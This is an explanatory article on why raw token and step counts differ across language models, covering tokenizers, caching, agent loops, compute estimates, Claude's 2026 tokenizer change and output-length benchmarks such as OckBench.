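# Why raw token and step counts are not comparable across language models

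## What tokens, forward passes and steps measure

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. It is often a whole short word and sometimes a fragment of a longer one. When a model operates as an agent, a step is one round of choosing an action, such as a web search or a command, and receiving the result. Tokens and steps are easy to count, and both are commonly used to measure how much effort a model put into a task. But equal counts can represent very different amounts of text, computation and search.

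Buyers compare token counts because most providers charge by the token. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Roberts, Han and Albanie observe that people compare prices and speeds per token as if every model's tokens were the same size. Daily use in China passed 140 trillion tokens by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, according to official figures in *Token-as-a-Utility* by Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026). Chinese mobile operators now sell monthly token allowances much as they sell data. Researchers compare counts to argue that one model or method reaches the same score with less work. Safety evaluators, who test whether a model can do something dangerous such as break into a computer network, may give every model the same token budget or step limit so that no model fails merely because it had fewer chances.

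### From prompt to answer

Before a model processes a prompt, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer's makers usually build this vocabulary by merging strings that occur often in sample text. Roberts and colleagues found that the common rule of thumb, which counts a token as four characters or three quarters of a word, is too simple. For example, the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens under one tokenizer and nine under another.

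The network then runs on those numbers. Each run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next pass, so one forward pass ordinarily produces one new token. The hardware can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. After that, an article in ACM Queue explains, the model generates tokens one at a time, and each depends on everything before it.

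Providers sort the tokens in their usage records into several kinds. Prompt tokens, or input tokens, cover everything the model receives, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and tool results. Output tokens are the ones it generates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens to work through the problem before answering. OpenAI hides these from the user but bills them as output, and they take up room in the context window (the most text a model can handle in one call). A single request may use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. An answer on OpenAI's forum, under the question *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token reply are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. A cap on output also applies to reasoning tokens, so a model can reach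 the cap before it produces any visible text.

Cached tokens are prompt tokens that the provider has already processed. When a request opens with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the stored intermediate results. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that cached tokens still require some computation, because the model has to read the stored results for each new token.

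Providers report cached tokens differently. A sample in xAI's *Prompt Caching* guide has 125 input tokens, 98 of them cached, and 48 output tokens, for a total of 173. In Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, the main input field excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, so the same request would show at most 27 input tokens. The two input counts would differ more than fourfold solely because of how the providers report them. A single total can also combine tokens with very different prices. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.20 per million input tokens read from the cache, so an output token costs 200 times as much as one read from the cache.

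### What a step contains

An agent needs software called a harness, which supplies the model's tools, calls the model repeatedly and records its steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model outputs a reply. A step is one call to the model together with the action that follows.

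Systems differ in what they count as one step. In Codex, a "turn" is everything between the user's message and the final reply, and Bolin notes that one turn may include hundreds of tool calls. The same session could therefore be logged as one turn or as 300 steps. Steps also vary in size. A model may generate ten tokens or ten thousand before it acts, and the command it issues may finish in a millisecond or run for days.

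The loop also makes token counts ambiguous, because Codex sends the whole conversation again with every call. Suppose a run starts with a 2,000-token prompt and has ten steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of model output and tool results. The tenth call has 11,000 input tokens, and all ten calls together have 65,000. Either figure could accurately be reported as the run's input. If the cache works, the provider newly processes only about 11,000 tokens, and computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. If the cache fails, computation grows roughly with the square of that length. Bolin lists some mundane causes of failure, such as a change in the available tools partway through. Codex also replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter version, so readers can't always tell from the size of the last prompt how much came before it.

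### Text, computation and sequence

By the usual rule, 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 English words, though the exact number depends on the tokenizer. The token count is of little use as a measure of computation unless we know how much arithmetic the model performs per token. Aun and colleagues rightly treat text length and computation as separate problems, because correcting for one does not correct for the other. Two models with identical tokenizers can still perform very different amounts of computation on the same sentence.

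A count can also represent the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, in which each operation has to wait for the result of an earlier one. A single attempt that generates 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 forward passes in sequence. Ten independent attempts of 1,000 tokens each use the same number of tokens and roughly the same amount of computation, but the longest chain is only a tenth as long. A 10,000-token prompt with a one-word answer involves hardly any chain. Chain length matters for problems in which each stage depends on the answer to the previous one. Running more attempts side by side (parallel sampling) raises the odds that one of them succeeds, but it doesn't give any attempt more steps in which to build on its own intermediate results.

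### The arithmetic behind one token

The standard estimate of work per token goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. In a forward pass each weight multiplies an incoming number, and the result goes into a running sum: one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. On top of that comes attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, and this part grows with the context:

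operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

A model's width is how many numbers it uses internally to represent one token. For short contexts, the attention term is small enough to ignore. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives that in a typical design, attention takes more computation than the rest of the model once the context exceeds about eight times the width. For a large model with a width of about 8,000, that is around 64,000 tokens. Generating a token at that point takes about twice as much computation as generating one near the start, though each counts as one token.

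Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and a small routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, the ones that process a given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and a Flash model with 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Under the rule, leaving attention aside, a token takes about 98 billion operations in Pro and about 26 billion in Flash.

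At long contexts, even the number of active parameters can be a poor guide to the computation needed per token. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, despite having more active parameters, because its form of attention requires less computation. The time and energy used per token also depend on how fast the hardware can move weights through memory and on how many users' requests share a forward pass.

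### An accounting identity

All of this fits into one line of bookkeeping:

W = Σ_b (T_b × c_b) + X

W is the total work on a task, in arithmetic operations. The sum runs over branches, where a branch is one line of model work, such as a single attempt or a subagent's part of the task. T_b is the number of tokens that branch b processes, including both prompt and output, and c_b is the average work per token in that branch. A cached token counts toward T_b once, when the model first processes it, and the work of attending to it later counts toward c_b. X is external computation, the work done outside the model's forward passes by programs that the model starts.

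The identity holds by definition, so it proves nothing by itself, but it helps show what a reported count leaves out. The count may omit hidden reasoning, which makes T_b look smaller than it is. It may also cover only the attempt that the system chose and omit the other branches. It gives no information about c_b and does not include X.

Chen and colleagues used this kind of estimate for pairs of models that pass information to each other, counting two operations per parameter per token for each model and adding the results. They estimated that a model with 4 billion parameters working alone used 9.18 trillion operations per question. The estimate rose to 10.18 trillion when a model with 14 billion parameters read the question, about 184 tokens, and passed its internal state to the small model, which then wrote a shorter answer. These totals imply about 810 tokens per question for the pair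 and about 1,150 for the small model alone, so the pair processed about 30% fewer tokens but used an estimated 11% more computation. The estimate is rough because it leaves out attention and the work of converting one model's state into a form the other can use, but including the conversion would raise only the pair's total.

The gap can be far wider when the count also omits part of the work. In an invented example, two runs each have a reported count of 10,000 tokens. Run A is a single attempt, and its count omits nothing. Run B uses a larger model and makes four attempts in parallel, each generating 10,000 visible and 30,000 hidden tokens, but its count includes only the visible tokens of the best attempt. Run B also starts a search program that keeps a graphics chip busy for 40 seconds at 100 trillion operations per second. The example leaves out prompts and attention.

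| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens per attempt, hidden ones included | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Attempts | 1 | 4 |
| Active parameters | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Operations per token | 20 billion | 100 billion |
| Model work | 200 trillion | 16,000 trillion |
| External computation (X) | 0 | 4,000 trillion |
| Total work (W) | 200 trillion | 20,000 trillion |

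Run B did a hundred times the work of run A. The larger model accounts for a factor of five, the hidden tokens for a factor of four and the extra attempts for another factor of four. These multiply to 80, and the search program accounts for the rest. The longest chain of forward passes differs much less, at 40,000 in run B and 10,000 in run A, because the four attempts ran in parallel.

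## A new tokenizer that raised Claude's token counts

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, which splits most text into more tokens than the one in Opus 4.6. Anyone can run the same text through both tokenizers to see how much a token count depends on the tokenizer. According to Anthropic, the same input takes roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the kind of content. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so an input that takes 35% more tokens costs 35% more.

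Outside measurements soon exceeded the top of that range. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted tokens for the system prompt of Opus 4.7, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. The new tokenizer split the same text into smaller pieces, producing 7,335 tokens against 5,039 under the old one, or 1.46 times as many. A 30-page PDF rose by only 8%. A large screenshot took three times as many tokens because Opus 4.7 accepts images at higher resolution, so the extra tokens represent visual detail that Opus 4.6 never received. A small image took almost the same number under both models (314 and 310).

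In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville measured the change in everyday use with logs from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. The sample covers over a million requests from customers who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. For each request, OpenRouter records Anthropic's token count and its own rougher count, which is one token for every four ordinary characters and one for each character outside the basic English set. OpenRouter counts the same way for every model, so a shift in the ratio between the two counts points to the tokenizer. The table gives prompt and reply lengths in OpenRouter's units.

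| Prompt length | Rise in Claude tokens for the same amount of text | Change in median reply length | Change in cost for the same amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | +15.3% |

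These figures compare different prompts from the same customers, so a change in what people sent could explain part of the rise. Still, the figures agree fairly well with Willison's direct test. The smaller rise for long prompts probably reflects their content. Programming agents account for most of the Opus traffic on OpenRouter, and the new tokenizer raises token counts less for code than for English.

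The third column matters for anyone who uses output tokens to judge effort. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 also thinks more at its higher effort settings, so both the new tokenizer and the extra thinking could raise output counts. OpenRouter separates the two effects by measuring text in a fixed unit. For prompts of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the median reply contained 30% more text. Summerville saw the same tokenizer inflation in replies as in prompts, so Anthropic's own count for those replies would have risen by about 74%, and the tokenizer would account for more than half of that rise. For the shortest prompts, replies shrank so much that customers paid slightly less than before.

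Bills rose less than token counts. Willison had expected costs to go up by around 40%, but for prompts above 2,000 tokens they rose by 12 to 27%. Caching explains much of the difference. For the longest prompts, 93% of the extra tokens went into the cache, where they cost a tenth of the usual price.

### Which models use the new tokenizer

Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released in June 2026, brought the same kind of change. Anthropic announced about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, checked this on three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a long Python file:

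| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 |
| Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 |
| Declaration, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 |
| Python code, 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 |

Opus 4.7 gave counts five or six tokens higher than Sonnet 5 for every document, whether the document was 3,000 tokens long or 56,000. Because the difference doesn't grow with the text, it more likely comes from fixed material around the message than from how the text is split, so the two models almost certainly share a tokenizer. The Chinese row shows that the change was uneven. The Chinese version took 42% more tokens than the English one under the old tokenizer, but the two take nearly the same number under the new one because the English count rose to about the Chinese level.

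Anthropic's newest models have kept the new tokenizer. Anthropic's *Token counting* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among six models that share it, with counts roughly 30% higher than on models before Opus 4.7. Opus 5.5 probably uses it too, since the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists many differences between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 but no change of tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and o-series reasoning models all use the same tokenizer. Their list predates GPT-6, so it doesn't show which tokenizer GPT-6 uses.

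The new tokenizer therefore makes a chart of tokens per task for successive Claude models jump in 2026, which readers could mistake for an increase in effort. Context window sizes before and after the change aren't directly comparable either. If a text takes 30% more tokens, a window of a million tokens holds only as much text as about 770,000 tokens did before.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

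Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding or a close variant. The method starts from single characters (or bytes, the units in which computers store them) and finds the most common pair of neighbours in a sample text. It merges that pair into a new vocabulary entry and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

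In a toy example, tokenizer A's sample consists of "the" four times, "that" three times, "then" twice and "cat" once. Tokenizer B's sample has "cat" five times, "can" four times, "hen" twice and "ten" once. Both tokenizers start with the same six letters (a, c, e, h, n, t) and make five merges, none of which crosses a space. The number in brackets is how often each pair occurred when the method chose it.

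| Merge | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h → th (9) | c + a → ca (9) |
| 2 | th + e → the (6) | ca + t → cat (5) |
| 3 | a + t → at (4) | ca + n → can (4) |
| 4 | th + at → that (3) | e + n → en (3) |
| 5 | the + n → then (2) | h + en → hen (2) |

Ignoring spaces, tokenizer A splits the words "then that cat" into four tokens (then, that, c, at), and tokenizer B splits them into seven (t, hen, t, h, a, t, cat). Both vocabularies have eleven entries, and the difference comes entirely from the sample texts. Vocabulary size also affects the count. If A had stopped after two merges, the same words would have taken eight tokens.

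Real vocabularies are far larger. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) tested 24 openly available tokenizers with vocabularies of between 32,000 and 256,000 entries. Many of them build their tokens from bytes. An English letter takes one byte, but a Chinese or Japanese character usually takes three, so a character with no entry of its own can turn into three tokens. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, averages only 0.6 Chinese characters per token.

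### How far tokenizers differ on the same text

Roberts and colleagues measured the differences between ten tokenizers in January 2026, including Claude's old tokenizer and those of Gemini, Grok, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama 4. They assembled eight kinds of text: essays, technical papers, Python code, web pages, financial tables, random identifiers, emojis and the first 100,000 digits of π. They drew 50 samples of at least 1,000 characters from each kind and calculated the average number of characters per token.

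For six of the eight kinds of text, the tokenizer with the most characters per token fitted about 20 to 50% more than the one with the fewest. For emojis and digits, the gap was about 100%. Byte-pair encoding merges strings that recur often, but no string of digits in π recurs much more often than any other, so the result for digits depends heavily on how many digits a tokenizer's makers allow in one token.

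The kind of text made a bigger difference than the tokenizer. For most models, characters per token varied by nearly a factor of ten between emojis and the most compressible text, and essays compressed about 25% better than technical papers. Rare words also raise the count. The Claude and Gemini tokenizers averaged well above 0.75 words per token on the 5,000 most common English words, but only 0.35 to 0.45 on words drawn at random from a large dictionary. A model will therefore use more tokens per page when writing about organic chemistry than when writing a letter.

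Differences between languages can be much larger. Aun and colleagues ran 1,012 sentences, each translated into 18 languages, through 16 tokenizers. The tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open model, produced 7.65 times as many tokens for the Tamil sentences as for the English ones, while the tokenizer of Gemma 3, Google's open model, produced 1.47 times as many. Malay, which uses the Latin alphabet, took between 1.22 and 1.62 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. For the same English text, the highest count from any tokenizer was 1.22 times the lowest, but for Tamil and Khmer it was more than five times the lowest.

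Code varied least. Aun and colleagues used ten tokenizers to count the tokens in solutions to 146 programming problems, each solved in 24 languages. For every language, the highest count was between 1.09 and 1.21 times the lowest. These ratios are at or below the bottom of the range that Roberts and colleagues give for their set, which includes Python code. The two studies used different tokenizers and different code, so neither figure should serve as a constant.

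Sixteen tokenizers lie within 22% of one another on English, yet a single revision of Claude's tokenizer raised the count for an English document by 42%. Chiu's measurements help explain this difference. On English encyclopedia articles, 24 open tokenizers averaged between 1.4 and 1.6 tokens per word. Their makers had used similar methods on samples with plenty of English, and some of the models share a vocabulary. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, reuses the one from Llama 2.

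Bigger vocabularies also bring diminishing returns in English. GPT-2's tokenizer, with 50,000 entries, keeps 61% of English words whole, and Gemma 2's, with five times as many entries, keeps 73%. So the open tokenizers cluster near the lowest count that the method can easily reach. Their spread describes only the tokenizers in the sample, and another developer's could fall outside it. A tokenizer that started at 1.4 tokens per word and then produced 42% more would reach about 2.0, well outside Chiu's range. The old Claude tokenizer used few tokens for common English words, so Claude's count may have risen in a similar way.

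A higher token count does not make a tokenizer worse. Chiu found no significant correlation between how few tokens a tokenizer uses for English text and its model's benchmark scores, and Anthropic describes the higher count as a tradeoff for better text processing.

### Converting tokens into characters or bytes

One fix is to count characters or bytes instead of tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue for this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* because a text's token count depends on the tokenizer, while its byte count does not. If Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 both wrote out the English Declaration, their token counts would differ by 42% but their byte counts would be identical. Byte counts are therefore the right way to compare how much each model wrote.

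The choice between characters and bytes hardly matters within one language, but it can reverse a comparison across scripts. Chiu reports that Gemma 2's tokenizer averages 5.2 characters per token in English and 2.2 in Chinese, so its English tokens are more than twice as long in characters. The Chinese tokens are longer in bytes, however, averaging about 6.6 to English's 5.2. Neither unit measures meaning, since a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a letter. It is better to compare languages using translations of the same text, as Aun and colleagues did.

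The conversion also requires the text itself, and for hidden reasoning a user often has only the token count. The user can at best estimate the text's length from the model's average on similar material, and the estimate will be rough if the hidden text is full of numbers or symbols. For some comparisons, converting would make little difference, because OckBench, a benchmark that compares how many tokens models use on the same problems, found that tokenizers explain little of the gap in token use between reasoning models.

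A more basic difficulty is that converting to bytes discards real information about computation. Generating a text in smaller pieces ordinarily takes more forward passes. The estimate of work per token from the previous section, summed over a text of T tokens, gives

operations for the text ≈ 2N × T + layers × width × T²

The first term is the computation done by the active parameters (N), and the second is attention. If a developer changes only the tokenizer and the same text takes 1.42 times as many tokens, the first term rises by 42% and the second roughly doubles, since 1.42 squared is about 2.02. If the model is generating the text, it also needs 42% more sequential forward passes, such as 14,200 instead of 10,000. A longer prompt adds arithmetic but doesn't add sequential passes.

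So part of the higher count reflects additional computation, which converting to bytes would hide. We can't tell from the token counts how much more computation Opus 4.7 does than Opus 4.6 on a given page, because Anthropic hasn't published the size of either model, and a smaller network could offset the additional passes. The calculation isolates the effect of the tokenizer by holding everything else fixed.

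Aun and colleagues calculate the error of a meter based on content alone. With the two tokenizers from the Tamil comparison, one model does about 1.5 times as much work on the Tamil text as on the same sentences in English, and the other does about 7.7 times as much. A meter based on content has to assign both models the same figure. The best compromise is about 2.5, which overstates the first model's work by 68% and understates the second's by 68%. For Malay, the error is at least 14%. This is one reason the common unit they propose, the Reference Inference Unit, starts from each model's own token counts.

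Measures of how well models predict text have a similar problem. The standard score adds up how many bits of surprise a model assigns to a text, and researchers divide the total by the number of bytes to compare models with different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the result still depends on vocabulary size, although several papers call it independent of the tokenizer. They tested untrained models, which give every vocabulary entry the same probability and so should all score the same. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, an untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries.

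Computation per byte has the same two factors, tokens per byte and operations per token. Dividing by bytes puts every model's total on a common scale of text length, but the total still depends on the tokenizer. A fair comparison of a Claude run from before April 2026 with one from after would therefore report text length and token count separately. This is easy, at least for the prompt, because Anthropic's token counter is free and accepts the same request under either tokenizer.

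## How much different models write to solve the same problems

Differences in how much models write before they answer can change a token count more than twentyfold, while switching tokenizers can change it by tens of percent. OckBench measures how much models write on a fixed set of 200 problems: 100 in mathematics, 60 in programming and 40 in science. Each model gets one attempt per problem, and the count includes both its reasoning and its answer. OckBench checks programs by running them and other answers by comparing them with a reference.

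The 2026 leaderboard has 37 entries, and some models appear several times at different effort settings. An effort setting is an option in the request that makes a model reason more or less. These three pairs had similar accuracy:

| Model (effort setting) | Accuracy | Output tokens per problem | Cost of output for all 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (max) | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
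| GPT-5.5 (low) | 75.0% | 1,603 | $9.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.0% | 42,243 | $29.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 |

The makers mention gaps of up to fivefold between models of similar accuracy, but the models in each of the first two pairs in the table differ by a factor of about 26. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 solved the same number of problems as GPT-5.5 did at low effort.

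The choice of problems widens the gaps. The makers began with a large pool, dropped the problems that nearly every model or almost no model solved, and kept those where token counts varied most between models. This is a sensible way to find differences, but we shouldn't expect a 26-fold gap on ordinary requests.

Generating more tokens also doesn't necessarily cost more or take more computation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 but cost half as much, because its tokens were roughly fifty times cheaper. It used about 2,200 trillion operations per problem to generate its output, assuming two operations per active parameter per token and ignoring attention. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated 13% fewer tokens but used about 7,100 trillion operations, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 80%.

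OckBench combines accuracy and length into one score:

score = accuracy − 10 × ln(tokens / 10,000 + 1)

Accuracy is in percentage points, and tokens is the average number of output tokens per problem. Because of the logarithm, going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens lowers the score by only about five points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash loses 22 points for length, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort loses fewer than three. The factor of 10 is a judgement call and isn't presented as the correct penalty for token use, but GPT-5.5 at medium effort stayed first at every factor tested from 10 to 25.

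### What the tokenizer check rules out

OckBench tested whether tokenizers could explain the gaps in token counts by running one model's complete outputs, including its long reasoning, through the tokenizers of several mainstream models. The totals differed by at most 10%, so a 26-fold gap between models with those tokenizers must come almost entirely from how much text they write.

The 10% figure applies to one model's writing about mathematics, code and science. It wouldn't hold for every language, since Aun and colleagues found far larger differences for Tamil and Khmer. The check also predates the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7, which raised Claude's token counts by well over 10% for both code and English.

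Correcting for the new tokenizer widens the gap between the two Claude models in the table. The token count fell by a factor of 3.8 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. If the new tokenizer uses about 30% more tokens for the same text, the text shrank by a factor of about five. Replies were also shorter in Summerville's logs, though only for short prompts. The leaderboard doesn't list an effort setting for either Claude model, so a difference in settings could account for some of the drop.

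The tokenizer can change the ranking of two models with close scores. Opus 4.7 scores 77.4, just behind GPT-5.4 at high effort, which scores 77.7. Dividing Opus 4.7's token count by 1.3, to convert it to the old tokenizer's units, raises its score to 78.5 and moves it ahead.

### Open and closed models on easier problems

An earlier study, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, used much easier problems and found smaller gaps. It tested models from 2025 on 19 prompts: five trivial questions such as the capital of Australia, six competition mathematics problems and eight logic puzzles. It chose problems that models could solve within 30,000 tokens and ran each prompt five times at high effort. Many closed models hide their reasoning, so the study compared the output tokens that providers billed. It divided each model's count by that of the most token-efficient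 closed models on the same prompt and then averaged the ratios, so that a long mathematics problem carried no more weight than a trivial question.

Open-weight models used about three times as many tokens as closed ones on the trivial questions, and less than twice as many on mathematics and logic puzzles. Mistral's Magistral models used the most, up to ten times the reference count on trivial questions and about three times on mathematics. Every model answered the trivial questions correctly, so the extra tokens did not improve accuracy there.

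Nous Research suggests that closed labs trim reasoning to save money while open labs aim for benchmark scores. That may be part of the reason, but open weights don't make a model wordy. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights, used the fewest tokens on the trivial questions.

The two studies also select problems in opposite ways. OckBench favours problems on which output lengths vary widely, while Nous Research avoided problems on which some models would have produced very long outputs, because of the 30,000-token limit. The typical gap on everyday work is probably between their results, though neither study measures it.

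### Where the extra tokens come from

Both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model from 2025, show their reasoning, so Nous Research could compare the texts. For a question about which continent Brazil is on, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning repeated the question and gave the answer. DeepSeek-R1-0528's reasoning also included a double-check of the answer, speculation about whether the user had a school assignment, and a decision not to mention the southern hemisphere.

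The difference was larger on a competition problem about the number of apples on six trees. DeepSeek's model averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. In the published sample, DeepSeek's model wrote out the same sequence and equation twice. After it reached the correct answer, 220, it continued for more than 30 lines before giving 220 again. gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases with little formatting and checked its result once.

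Abandoned attempts also add tokens. One of the logic puzzles asks how quickly four people with a single torch can cross a bridge at night, and the researchers included a version with no solution. It produced the longest reasoning of any puzzle because models tended to try many solutions before giving up. In OckBench, token use also stayed high and varied widely on the problems that models almost never solved, and Gemini 3 Flash often ran until it hit its output limit of about 64,000 tokens.

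How much a model writes depends heavily on training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, another round of checking carries no penalty and occasionally catches an error. Developers can change this by penalising length. A method called DIET makes the penalty heavier on problems the model usually solves and lets it fall towards zero on hard ones. OckBench applied DIET to a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Average output on mathematics problems fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, and accuracy went from 14.5% to 15.5%. The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much, but more than 40% of the original tokens were evidently unnecessary.

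### Token use in late 2026

The gaps persist among newer models. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), both models scored 53 on the testing company's Intelligence Index, which combines evaluations of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1. Even if Claude's tokenizer uses 30% more tokens than OpenAI's for the same text, Fable 5.1 wrote more than twice as much. Newer versions of both models have come out since.

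A small part of the Claude figure may come from other models, because some requests that Anthropic's safety filters flag go to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that these two models generated about 4% of the output tokens counted for Fable 5.1.

Step counts also differed. On GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis recorded 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra did somewhat worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too early on some tasks.

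"Tokens per task" is an average that depends on how the tester combines very different tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, dividing a model's total output tokens by the number of tasks. By August, it was weighting each evaluation by its share of the index. The two methods can give very different results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one evaluation with 3,000 short questions and another with 91 long office projects, each worth 15% of the index. Suppose a model used 1,000 tokens per question and 100,000 per project. Dividing the total by the number of tasks gives about 3,900 tokens per task, while weighting the two evaluations equally gives 50,500. Readers therefore can't tell whether models became wordier over the summer by comparing a June figure with a September one. Artificial Analysis also uses the providers' own token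 counts where they report them, and these include hidden reasoning.

### One model at several effort settings

A single model's counts can vary widely. The table shows counts for GPT-5.5 on OckBench and for GPT-6 Astra on a later version of the Intelligence Index. The GPT-6 Astra figures are from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Effort setting | GPT-5.5: accuracy | GPT-5.5: tokens per problem | GPT-6 Astra: index score | GPT-6 Astra: tokens for the whole index |
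|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 260 | – | – |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 43 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 52 | 18.2 million |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | 55 | 32.3 million |
| Max | – | – | 57 | 54.3 million |

GPT-5.5 used 51 times as many tokens at its highest setting as with reasoning off. Without reasoning, it averaged nine tokens per science problem, enough for little more than the answer, and still got 35% right. GPT-6 Astra used about five times as many tokens at max as at low. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a range of about eightfold in Claude Opus 5's token use on GDPval.

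Changing a setting can reverse a comparison between two models, so a claim that one model uses fewer tokens than another is incomplete without the settings. On OckBench, Claude Opus 4.7 used 7,481 tokens per problem, which is more than GPT-5.5 used at medium effort and fewer than GPT-5.5 used at high effort.

A higher effort setting doesn't guarantee a higher average token count. On OckBench's mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 averaged 4,646 tokens at low effort, 3,235 at medium and 659 at high. Failed requests may be part of the reason. OckBench scores a failed request as a wrong answer but leaves it out of the average length, and the published averages imply that at least about 18 of the 100 mathematics requests failed at high effort.

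### Whether longer reasoning is more accurate

Across models, output length is a poor guide to accuracy. Nine entries on OckBench's leaderboard reached at least 80% accuracy, with average outputs ranging from 3,177 to 83,585 tokens. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had the longest outputs, at 116,222 tokens per problem, and the lowest accuracy, at 21.5%. A much larger model from the same family, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, reached 67.5% with 26,178 tokens per problem. By the two-operations rule, the small model did about half as much computation per token but more than twice as much per problem.

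Longer reasoning often accompanies wrong answers because harder problems lead to both. Across nine OpenAI entries on OckBench, token use generally rose as the share of correct answers fell. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 95% of them right, but writes 20,000 on hard ones and gets 30% right. Its long answers are usually wrong, but cutting them short could make its results on the hard problems worse.

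Some models also adjust their output length to a problem's difficulty much more than others do. Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 tokens on nearly every OckBench problem, so a user couldn't tell from its token count which problems were hard for it. Nous Research found that token counts also depend on the kind of problem. Changing a number in a competition mathematics problem barely affected the count, but altered versions of well-known logic puzzles took many more tokens than the originals, probably because models had seen the originals and their solutions in training.

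The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from giving the same model the same problems and changing only the effort setting. The tokenizer and network stay the same, so more output tokens mean more forward passes, and accuracy usually rises. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 26% to 90% this way. Within one model, the token count is therefore a reasonable measure of effort, but the gains from additional tokens shrink quickly. GPT-6 Astra gained nine points on the index from the 7.9 million tokens added between low and medium effort, but only two points from the 28.7 million added between high and max.

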